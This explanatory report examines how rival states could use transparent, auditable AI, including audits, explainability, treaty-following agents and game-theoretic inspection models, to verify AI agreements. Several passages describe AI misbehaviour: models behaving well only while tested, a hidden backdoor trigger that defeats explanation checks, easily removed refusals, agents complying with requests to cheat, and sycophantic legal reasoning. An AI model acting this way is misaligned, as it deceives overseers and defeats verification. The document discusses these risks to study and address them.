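# Transparent and auditable AI as a basis for trust between rival parties and countries

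## What would be made visible, to whom, and what trust means

The idea behind transparent and auditable AI is that rival states or companies with little trust in each other could still cooperate on AI if each could inspect how the other's systems reach decisions, how developers built them, and what purposes they serve. This idea is hard to define precisely because "transparent" and "trust" each cover several things, and a state can have one kind of transparency or trust without the others.

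Suppose two rival states, A and B, each promise that nobody on their territory will put a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) into wide use until it has passed safety tests that both governments have agreed on. Neither state can see inside the other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a promise of this kind to introduce the problem and explains why states would find it hard to keep. If A holds a model back for testing and B does not, A falls behind and still faces any dangers B's untested model creates. So A may want the agreement and intend to honour it, but break it because it cannot tell whether B is complying.

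An AI model of this sort is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. To train it, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Running the model, or inference, means giving the trained network an input, such as a question, and having it calculate an output. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised chips and processing time on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the first and largest stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

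Two facts complicate the promise. Developers keep refining a model after its main training, so the weights that passed a test in March may not be the weights running in June. They can also use a model inside their own organisation, where outsiders see little of it, without releasing it. A and B would have to agree in writing whether internal use counts as deployment.

### Three things B could show

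The least B could disclose is a single decision. If one of its AI systems flagged a ship belonging to A as a threat, for example, B could release the input data, the output, and the model's written reasoning (also called the chain of thought), which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The officers deciding whether to act on the warning need this first. After a mistake, A above all may ask for it, as may the public, allies whose ships sail in the same waters, and a neutral inspector investigating the incident. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of military AI, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, towards a force's own operators, from external transparency, towards outsiders. Marijan finds militaries more willing to commit to internal transparency and thinks outside audits of their systems are unlikely.

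B could instead disclose how a developer built and tested a model, including where the training data came from, how much compute the training took, which tests the model failed and what the developer changed afterwards. Developers publish some of this, for instance in a model specification, which states how they intend a model to behave. A domestic regulator might see much more. An ally's testing institute or a neutral inspector might see part of it under a duty of confidence, while a rival would usually see only what the public sees. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, doubt that such material earns much trust. Careful procedure inside a company is not evidence of how its system performs in use, and outsiders cannot confirm a voluntary disclosure that nobody has checked. A firm that discloses its system's weak points also reveals them to its competitors.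 States face a similar problem, the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses to a rival.

A mainly wants to know whether B, as a state, is keeping its promise, which extends beyond any one decision or developer and covers models that B has never mentioned. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, checking that B's declared AI projects follow the rules and checking that B has no large undeclared ones. Testing B's public chatbot would help A little with either task. It would miss systems that B runs in secret, such as those used for disinformation or cyber-attacks; B might recognise the tester and provide a better-behaved model; and the answers would not reveal how the developer had trained the model. The most important audience is A, whether it inspects for itself or accepts a neutral inspector's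 finding. B's own officials are also an audience, because they have to know what their companies are doing before they can answer for them. Allies and the public may learn only the result.

Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. B could explain every decision of a properly tested model while running an untested one elsewhere. A could also confirm that every large model in B had passed its tests, even though nobody in either country understood why any of them gave a particular answer. Perfect compliance would not make the models safe, either. Baker and colleagues point out that whether a score below an agreed limit means less danger is a separate problem. The methods they describe apply to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so smaller projects could go undetected.

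### From transparency to verification

Transparency means making information about an AI system, its developer or its use available to a named audience. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar definition that includes audiences inside and outside the developer's organisation. Naming the audience matters because a file that B's defence ministry can read but A cannot is transparent only to the ministry.

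Suppose B publishes a model's weights. This is very open, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only a huge set of numbers, which don't explain the model's outputs. The model still lacks explainability, the degree to which someone can tell a person why a system produced a particular output. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, interpretability, for how well humans understand a model's inner workings. A system might give a fluent reason for each output even if nobody understood its inner workings, and that reason could be wrong without anybody noticing.

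An AI system is auditable if outsiders have the records and access they need to check claims about it. Publishing the source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, may not be enough. If B publishes every line and its rival A finds nothing to object to, A's engineers have still learned nothing about the running system unless they can match the published code to the software in B's data centre. Similarly, a complete log of the system's inputs and outputs is useless to A if nobody outside B may read it.

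An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its maker. Bengio and colleagues also count an organisation's review of its own systems, though such a review gives a rival little evidence. The criteria need to be definite. Brundage and colleagues want developers to make claims precise enough to be proven wrong. By that standard, a promise to act in society's interests is of little use to an auditor, who could more easily check a claim such as "this model passed the agreed tests before release".

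Even a good audit can leave A's question open. An auditor hired by B's leading laboratory might confirm that a model had passed every test, and A would still not know whether that model was the one in use or whether another laboratory had skipped the tests. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. Researchers call the party that shows it is complying the prover and the party that checks the verifier. A and B would each be both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out what A would need to check a safety test in B: assurance that the test ran on the right model, protection for both sides' secrets while it ran, and a test that works. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a test might miss a problem because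 the model behaves well only while being tested.

Verification ends with a finding about whether a state has complied. Baker and colleagues distinguish it from enforcement, which means penalising or stopping a violator, but they note that a state which turns inspectors away may be presumed to be cheating. States can also exchange information without verifying it. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as giving notice of a large training run or swapping data, meant to reduce the risk that rivals misread each other, without limiting arms.

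### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the belief that another party will cooperate when it could gain by not doing so. This is close to the political scientist Andrew Kydd's definition, quoted in Wheeler (2008), that A trusts B if A believes B would rather return A's cooperation than exploit it. A party is trustworthy if it deserves that belief, whether or not anyone holds it. McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

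To rely on a party or system is to act as if it will perform, for whatever reason, including the ability to catch it cheating. Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints the person relying on it. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Annette Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Katherine Hawley's view that it is commitment. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch, whoever eats the leftovers is relying on that habit. Once the colleague has agreed to bring lunch for two, failing to do so breaches trust. Hawley's account fits rival states better than Baier's does, because A and B have exchanged promises and neither has to believe that the other wishes it well.

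Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system. The philosopher Karen Jones accepts that firms and government bodies have something like a will, and so can be trusted, but holds that people can only rely on machinery. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that people can trust AI because they attribute intentions to it. This disagreement matters little for A and B, because the promise came from a government, which can break its word even if its model is flawless.

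If inspectors visit B and report that every model they examined had passed its tests, A keeps its side of the bargain for another year, so it relies on B more. It may not trust B more, because good behaviour under a strong deterrent reveals little about motives. Suppose A had put the chance that B would keep the promise unwatched at 30%. If the inspections are so thorough that even a B inclined to cheat would comply, a clean report was certain either way, and the figure stays at 30%. If such a B would have cheated regardless, and inspectors catch half of all cheats, a clean report raises the figure to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%.

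Some research on individuals points the same way. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 study in which binding contracts seemed to keep the parties from reading each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. The wider literature is divided. Robbins (2016) describes one body of work in which outside constraints raise trust in the short run but undermine it in the long run, and argues that constraints raise trust to the extent that people attribute the other party's apparent trustworthiness to the situation. An expectation that rests on the situation sounds more like reliance than trust as defined above, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions. It is also unclear whether governments draw the same inferences as individuals.

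Inspection might even damage trust. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots examined, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way. A well-known account from management research, by Mayer and colleagues, treats monitoring and trust as separate matters, but *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) observes that constant monitoring may still lead employees to think less of their employer's benevolence. Insurance seems harmless by comparison. A parent can lend a teenager the car and buy extra cover without any loss of trust, and A could presumably keep its defences up in the same way. In any case, inspection can do little damage to trust between rivals who have almost none to begin with. A and B would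 have something like what *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". Scher and Thiergart think strong verification is crucial whether the approach is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify".

Theorists disagree about whether reliance of this kind can grow into trust. Wheeler, following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects to definitions like Kydd's because a party that keeps its promises out of self-interest will break them when its interests change. The political theorist Russell Hardin counted self-interest as a sufficient motive if it is an interest in continuing the relationship. On his view, years of valuable cooperation might give A grounds for confidence that B would not cheat even if it could do so undetected, whereas Hollis would also require B to have come to regard the promise as binding.

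Reliance can be well or poorly founded. Brundage and colleagues note that people trust aircraft manufacturers because of the laws, technologies and institutions around air safety, not because of advertising. Strictly speaking, passengers rely on the manufacturers, and have good reason to. A might have much worse reasons for relying on B. If B skilfully forged its test records, for example, A would have plenty of information but a partner that was cheating. More information, better-founded reliance and greater trust are therefore separate results, and a measure that produces one may produce neither of the others.

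### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model, which describes mathematically what each of two parties wants and knows, can show when inspection would make cooperation the sensible choice for both, but not whether any real pair of governments meets those conditions. Technical tests can settle whether a system's explanation matches what it computed, or whether an inspector could confirm which model ran without taking its weights. A good result means that a check is possible, but B might still refuse it. Experiments and surveys record what people believe and do after seeing an explanation, a label or an audit report. They are valuable for questions about belief, but findings about individuals are hard to apply to a defence ministry.

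The arms control record is closer to the case of A and B because it concerns governments that had reason to fear one another. Its weakness as a guide is that inspectors can count missiles, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. Disclosure laws now in force can show what developers release under legal pressure and whether anyone checks it, but a company answering to its own regulator is in a different position from a state answering to a rival. Only dealings between rival governments give direct evidence of what a rival believed or did. A meeting or a joint statement would be weak evidence of trust. It would be better evidence if something B had let A see led A to think cheating less likely, or to choose to leave itself more exposed to B.

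## Proposals for building trust through open and checkable AI

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways for one country to learn whether a rival is keeping its promises about AI. Some would let outside auditors inspect the rival's companies. Others would build the promise into the AI systems themselves, or have the stronger state accept limits on its own actions. None is yet in force between rival governments.

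### Checkable claims and independent audits

In 2020, when many AI developers were adopting non-binding ethical principles, Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make specific claims about their systems and practices that outsiders could test, and that the field build the tools to check them. They also asked how a developer could confirm that a competitor is following good practice and not cutting corners to get ahead, a smaller version of the problem between rival countries. A developer that could confirm this would feel less pressure to cut corners itself.

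"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: outside audits, red-team exercises (in which testers look for ways to misuse a system), bounties for people who find flaws, and the sharing of information about accidents. Three concern software: audit trails that would, for example, let an investigator trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's crash, more research on interpretability, and more research on ways to train models without exposing private data. The other three concern hardware: chips with better security features, precise accounts of the computing power a project uses, and public money for compute so that academics can check companies' claims. The paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that public bodies would still have to give developers reasons to behave well.

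Outside audits have since become the most detailed part of this programme. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit institute to promote them (Fortune, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publication alone cannot justify confidence in a frontier developer, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Auditors would see those details, including model internals, computing records and the minutes of safety decisions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full findings, and the public would get a summary. Everyone else would rely on the auditor's judgement, much as investors rely on the auditors of company accounts.

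The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Suppose A wants to know whether a laboratory in B is secretly running an untested model. An audit at the lowest level typically lasts a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors test a declared model from the outside and accept most of what the company tells them about everything else, so they would miss the secret one. At the next level, they spend months, and perhaps a million dollars or more, reading internal records, rerunning some of the company's tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. This would expose sloppiness but could still miss a hidden system. At the third level, auditors stay for years with full access to every model, and a complete account of the company's computing power would reveal any large undeclared training run.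 Even so, A would expect the laboratory to cheat at nearly every opportunity, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues concede that someone with that expectation would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

Only the top level, called "treaty-grade", would satisfy such a sceptic. Several audit teams working independently of one another would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who revealed unaccounted-for compute. Governments would probably have to take part, and the teams might need members from more than one country. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think the United States and China may eventually need audits like this to check common safety standards. The two upper levels were not feasible when they wrote, but they guessed that the third might be ready in early 2027 and the top one in late 2027 if large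 investments began soon. Either could cost several million dollars a year.

Testing a model's behaviour from the outside takes fewer resources than studying its inner workings, but *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that such tests cannot answer the questions regulators now ask. It recommends that companies which already let outsiders test models before release also let them study the models' inner workings.

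An auditor needs independence from the company as well as access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) scores AI agents that act as auditors from 0 to 3 on three scales of independence: who appointed the auditor (P), whose model it runs on (S) and where its evidence comes from (E). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), because a cheat needs only one weak point. A regulator's appointee that runs on the audited company's own model and reads the company's own logs scores 3, 0 and 0, so its grade is 0, even though the average is 1. Giving a regulator's appointee the top score makes sense when a company faces its own government. Between rival countries A and B, however, A would presumably give a lower score to any auditor that B's government had chosen.

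Auditors also have secrets to protect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the prompts that outside evaluators use to test its model, which makes it harder for Google to prepare the model for the test. A would want similar protection when auditing B, since its questions might reveal which of B's capabilities it feared most.

### Explanations as a diplomatic tool

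*Forging Digital Trust Across Borders* (Vasile, 2025) focuses on explainability. Vasile assumes that countries hold back from joint AI projects largely because they cannot see how one another's systems reason. A country that receives a partner's model may fear that it contains a hidden off switch, copies sensitive data or reflects foreign values. Vasile argues that if the country's engineers could question the model and get reasons for its outputs, they could satisfy themselves that it did only what the supplier had promised, without needing the source code or training data. Experts from the two countries could then discuss evidence instead of relying on diplomatic assurances.

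The engineers might use tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, or alter the input slightly and see how the output changes. In a joint health project, for instance, each country could train a shared model on its own patients' records and send back only the resulting adjustments to the model. Before joining, each country's scientists could change one patient's record and measure the effect on those adjustments, to test whether the model was memorising individuals. For other tasks, the countries could agree to use only simple models whose rules anyone can read, such as a decision tree for judging compliance with emissions limits.

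This could work well for honest mistakes. If a skin-cancer model trained mostly on European patients fails on darker skin, a tool that shows which parts of the image the model used may help engineers correct it. Counting errors for each patient group would also reveal such bias, so Vasile goes too far in calling explainability the only way to detect it.

Deliberate concealment is much harder to find. Vasile suggests that an ally could show a targeting system 10,000 images and check its reasons for classifying each one. Suppose the supplier had trained the system to fail whenever an image contained a pattern that occurs in one image in a million. The chance that 10,000 random images would include the pattern is about 1%. If they didn't, every explanation could be accurate and the ally would still not know about the sabotage. This would be harder to hide in a decision tree, but nobody can build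 one that matches a frontier model's abilities. A country can also feed false readings to an emissions model, even an open one.

Vasile also holds that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for high-stakes collaboration. Its necessity seems doubtful for an agreement like the one between A and B, because A can check compliance without understanding the models' outputs. Most of Vasile's cases involve partners who already want to work together, such as NATO forces or intelligence agencies, and so can expect to handle each other's systems. Vasile accepts that explanations can mislead and wants an "IAEA for algorithms", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify them. States would then have to trust the certifier, which would need much of the same access as a treaty-grade auditor.

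### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building a state's treaty commitments into the AI agents that carry out its orders. These agents take an instruction in ordinary language and then act on their own over many steps. A treaty-following agent would obey its government except where an order, or a step towards carrying it out, would breach a treaty that the government had designated in advance.

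Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about the alternative, a loyal but lawless agent, or "henchman". It might break a treaty because its government told it to, or because it judged that its government would benefit. A could not tell which and would probably assume the worst, so even an honest B would struggle to prove its good faith. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. AI agents have less reason to refuse or leak. The two authors cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

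Suppose countries A and B agree not to use AI against each other's power grids, and an official in B orders an agent to find a way into A's. Before acting, the agent would reason in writing about the order. It would look for treaty provisions that the order might breach and consider what each could plausibly mean. If the text was ambiguous, it could consult other rules of international law or past rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. Repeating this analysis for every action would take a lot of computation, so agents might reserve it for doubtful cases.

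It is easy to judge whether a treaty allows an AI agent to break into a power grid. It is harder to judge whether the agent may study the grid's weaknesses to defend against a similar attack, and the answer depends on how the agent interprets the treaty. The agent could follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and give the treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties could also write their own rules and let a tribunal settle disputes. Models were already fairly good at legal argument in 2025, when experimenters anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the Jessup moot court, a leading international law competition. Judges gave the submissions average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation.

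An AI agent's legal argument can be good and still be biased. Developers often train models on human approval, which can teach them to tell users what they want to hear. A's and B's agents might therefore each resolve every doubt in their own side's favour. Reading the agents' reasoning may not help, because the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without having used it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could instead test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, without insisting on knowing how the agents had reached them. People similarly accept human judges without being able to read their minds.

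If B's agent broke the treaty anyway, B might deny responsibility. The UN's International Law Commission has drawn up articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act, but the drafters were thinking of people such as officials, not software. Maas and Olasunkanmi would interpret the articles more broadly, so that an agent's acts counted as those of the state that deployed it. They see no need to make agents legal persons. They think the scheme could work even if states didn't settle who was responsible, but settling it would protect A better, because B would answer for a breach whether or not it had ordered one.

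All this is of little use to A unless the agents B deploys are the treaty-following ones. B could publish the treaty text and the standing instructions it gives its agents, but A would need evidence that every agent was running with them and would continue to do so. B could also pass a forbidden task to another department's agents, to a private contractor or to human staff. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that one department could pass tasks to another's agents, and leave private agents for later work. They hope that treaty-following agents would ease the transparency-security trade-off by reducing the need for intrusive inspections. A might have less need to watch B's operations, but would have to check B's software and data centres more closely.

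B might not be able to keep its agents within the treaty even if it tried. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there is no known way to make a model consistently do what its developers intend.

### A leading state that limits itself

Treaty-following agents would bind both sides, while Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what one state could do by itself if it pulled far ahead in AI. They imagine the United States approaching AI so powerful that its adversaries fear for their survival and consider attacking first. It is uncertain whether AI could ever give a country such dominance, but the fear alone might start a war. They use "restraint" to mean convincing those adversaries that the United States would not threaten their existence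 even if it could easily do so.

A promise alone would not convince rivals, because a government that planned to break it would make the same one. Expensive gestures don't help much either. Suppose an aggressive government would gain G from dominating its rivals and has already spent s on gestures of goodwill. It ends up with G − s if it goes ahead and −s if it holds back, so it still gains G by going ahead, however large s was. A penalty c for breaking its word would deter it only if c were greater than G, which might be enormous. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary and a dominant country would need other countries' good opinion less. Intentions can also change. A rival might believe the current president but fear the next one, or fear that power would change either of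 them.

One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. Anyone, including adversaries, could read a published specification. The government could add a public procedure for amending it, audits whenever an agency removed the restriction, and tight limits on access to the altered model. A rival would then learn something from the specification and more from any attempt to change it, but would still depend on American institutions to report such attempts honestly.

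Training may not make a model follow its specification, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove a trained refusal. Treaty-following agents share this second weakness. To treat the restriction as a guarantee, a rival would have to check the American models it knew about and rule out secret ones. Patell and Guest regard both tasks as extremely difficult.

They therefore suggest combining the specifications with other measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and narrowing the exceptions that let a president withhold news of covert operations. Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons that AI had helped to invent, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

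A more speculative idea is for a country to back a promise not to attack its rivals by putting something valuable in a third party's hands. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with very powerful AI might consider the loss trivial, or take the chips back by force.

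Patell and Guest think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance, but they are more hopeful about one that was unsure. Suppose a rival sees a 40% chance of American dominance, and a 50% chance that a dominant United States would threaten its survival. The overall danger is then 20%. Measures that halved the second figure would cut the danger to 10%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The second figure is the rival's estimate of how the United States would behave when nobody could stop it, so lowering it would increase trust itself, not only reliance.

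### Verification before trust

Part of the difficulty for China, according to Dong (2026) in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, is that the standards for deciding which models are dangerous come mainly from American institutions and deal with American products. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that outsiders learn little about who carried out an assessment, and that access to the models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first offered only to selected institutions. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" now also serve as tools of industrial policy that shield certain firms.

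Dong accepts that the dangers are real and offers no evidence that anyone designed a standard to protect a company. But the complaint has force even if everyone acted in good faith. If one side chooses a test's questions and pass mark, the other has reason to doubt the result, even when it is correct. Dong also acknowledges that an open safety pledge means little to Washington if outsiders cannot check it.

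Dong proposes that rivals cooperate before they rebuild trust, reversing the usual advice. The Cold War powers did this when they agreed to monitor each other's weapons. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would decide together which capabilities to test before release, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. Developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Third parties would repeat the tests, and cryptography would let them confirm the records without learning the model's weights or data. The checks would continue after release, since models change quickly. Dong describes the purpose as making trust less necessary. If the proposal succeeded, rivals would have better grounds for relying on each other, though they might not come to trust each other. They would still have to agree on red lines and test data,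 which Dong expects to remain contentious.

About two weeks before Dong's essay appeared, more than 1,200 employees of leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" to ask for similar tools, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development, in case the world needed them, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

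OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) collects comments from people who signed it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more domestic openness about training and internal use, but did not think this would end an international race. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China could begin without waiting for a global agreement. Mowshowitz also quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter understated the danger and questioned how oversight would solve the problem.

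In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says each side might have to prove, for example, that certain chips are running models and not training them, or that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds equipment for such checks, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

Some agreements would have to limit research as well, which can be harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes placing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors, and using AI to screen code for forbidden work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns against introducing such controls too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists,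 a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for an international system. Rival companies would then face the same problem as A and B, since each would need to know that the others had slowed down.

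Britain has suggested a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reports Andy Burnham's call on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham's government hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to establish common standards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing an AI law at home. The compact's value to rivals would depend heavily on who did the checking, because a country would learn little from a clean report on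 a rival's companies if the rival had appointed the inspectors.

### The proposals compared

Most of these proposals depend partly on knowing that the system an outsider examined is the one in use. Each also has its own main assumption.

| Proposal | What outsiders would see | Who would check | How reliance or trust would follow | Assumption it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable claims | Users, regulators and competitors see precise claims and the evidence for them | Auditors, academics and other developers | False claims become riskier, and competitors feel less pressure to cut corners | Outsiders can test the claims that matter |
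| Graded audits | Auditors see company secrets; the public sees a summary | Independent auditors, with governments at the top level | Others rely on the auditors' conclusions | A rival accepts the auditors as independent |
| Explainable AI | A partner country sees reasons for a system's outputs | The partner's engineers and an international certifier | The partner satisfies itself that the system has no hidden purpose | Explanations expose what a supplier wants to hide |
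| Treaty-following AI | Treaty partners see the agents' instructions and test results | The treaty partners, perhaps with a tribunal | Agents refuse orders that would breach the treaty | The state uses only the agents that its partners tested |
| Demonstrating restraint | Everyone sees model specifications and legal limits on the use of force | Mainly the leading state's own institutions | Rivals see less danger and less reason to attack first | Today's commitments will still bind a far more powerful state |
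| Verification before trust | Outside testers see test results and tamper-evident records | Third parties, using methods that rivals design together | Cheating becomes harder, so states need less trust | Rivals can agree on what to test |
| Pacing the frontier | Other states see evidence of how companies use chips and models | International verifiers, once states create them | Each side can slow down without fearing that the other will race ahead | The tools will be ready before anyone needs them |
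| Manchester Compact | Other countries see reports of risks and incidents | Independent safety checkers | Shared rules and reports make each country's conduct easier to judge | Countries will report incidents that embarrass them |

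## When openness helps cooperation in theory, and when it backfires

Whether an inspection of B's AI projects should change A's behaviour depends on what each state stands to gain and lose. Suppose each can show restraint, by holding back untested models, or race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 3, because it gains a lead but faces the dangers of its own untested model, and a state that shows restraint alone gets 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states like mutual restraint best, and each will race only if it fears the other will.

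Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. If A puts the probability at 60%, it will race.

### How good an audit has to be

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is complying, and an auditor then examines B. The audit passes compliant states 95% of the time and violators 40% of the time. If B passes, A's estimate rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%, and A should show restraint. If violators pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, and A should still race. The break-even rate is 47.5%, because a compliant B is then twice as likely to pass as a cheating one, which moves A from even odds to the two-to-one odds it needs to show restraint.

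If A is more suspicious, it needs a better audit. When A starts with an estimate of 30%, a pass is enough only if the audit passes no more than about 20% of violators. A second audit can make up for a weak first one. Passes from two audits that each miss 60% of violators would raise A's estimate from 50% to about 71%, if the audits' errors are independent. If both teams would overlook the same hidden data centre, A learns nothing new about it from the second report.

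A also has to know how often the audit misses cheating, and rivals have few known cases to judge by. If A thought miss rates of 40% and 60% were equally likely, a pass would raise its estimate that B is complying to 65.5%, just short of what it needs. False alarms matter more to B. A compliant state fails this audit one time in 20, and with the better version a failure cuts A's estimate to about 8%.

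### When belief is not enough

If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for any p. Even if A were certain that B would comply, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by showing restraint. If the two states play once and neither can respond to what the other does, A would learn from a perfect audit only that it could easily exploit B.

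Inspection works here only if it lets the other side respond. Suppose that whenever A catches B cheating, A can start racing in time to cut B's payoff from 5 to 2. If A catches cheats with probability d, cheating is worth 5 − 3d to B, which is no better than honesty once d reaches 1/3. That threshold rises to about 37% if 5% of compliant states fail the audit by mistake and each mistake sets off a race. An audit that 60% of violators pass still catches 40%, so it could deter B in this game even though it was too weak to reassure A in the first one. But catching B would be of little use if B could build a decisive lead before A could respond.

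Deterrence of this kind gives A a reason to rely on B without trusting it. Andrew Kydd studied how a state could instead earn trust, by making a gesture that an untrustworthy state would not find worthwhile. Suppose A doesn't know whether B has the payoffs of the assurance game or those of the prisoner's dilemma, and will show restraint only if B makes the gesture. Leaving aside what B gives up to make the gesture, an honest B gains 2 from it (4 instead of 2) and an exploitative B gains 3 (5 instead of 2). A can't tell them apart by a gesture that requires the same sacrifice from both, because the exploitative B would sacrifice more to make it.

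Offering to open up can signal honesty only if an exploitative state would lose more by doing so than an honest one. An honest B might lose 1 by opening its data centres, while an exploitative B might lose 3.5 because it would first have to dismantle its secret projects. Only the honest B would then open them, so A would learn something from the offer before any inspector arrived. The signal fails if honest states also have a lot to lose by opening up.

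### What else inspectors might see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both would save money by doing so. They blame the transparency-security trade-off, in which the inspections that let a rival check for cheating may also teach it things that would help it win a war. They don't think fear of secret cheating is enough to explain the problem, since a state could always let inspectors go wherever they liked.

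In the model, A can attack B, start an arms race or offer B a share of whatever the two dispute. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend secretly on a new weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that everything in dispute is worth 100. A war would leave A with 60 and B with 30, and destroy the remaining 10. If B secretly developed the weapon, it would get 60 from a war instead of 30. Each attempt to develop it costs B 1 and has a 20% chance of success. Ignoring any discount on future payoffs, B's expected gain from an attempt is 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5.

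A deal would save the 10 that a war destroys, so A can offer B up to 10 for complying. B loses this reward if the weapon works, because A then finds out, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If A detects failed attempts with probability τ, B's expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which reaches 5 when τ is 37.5%. If A's spies and satellites detect at least that share of failed attempts, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

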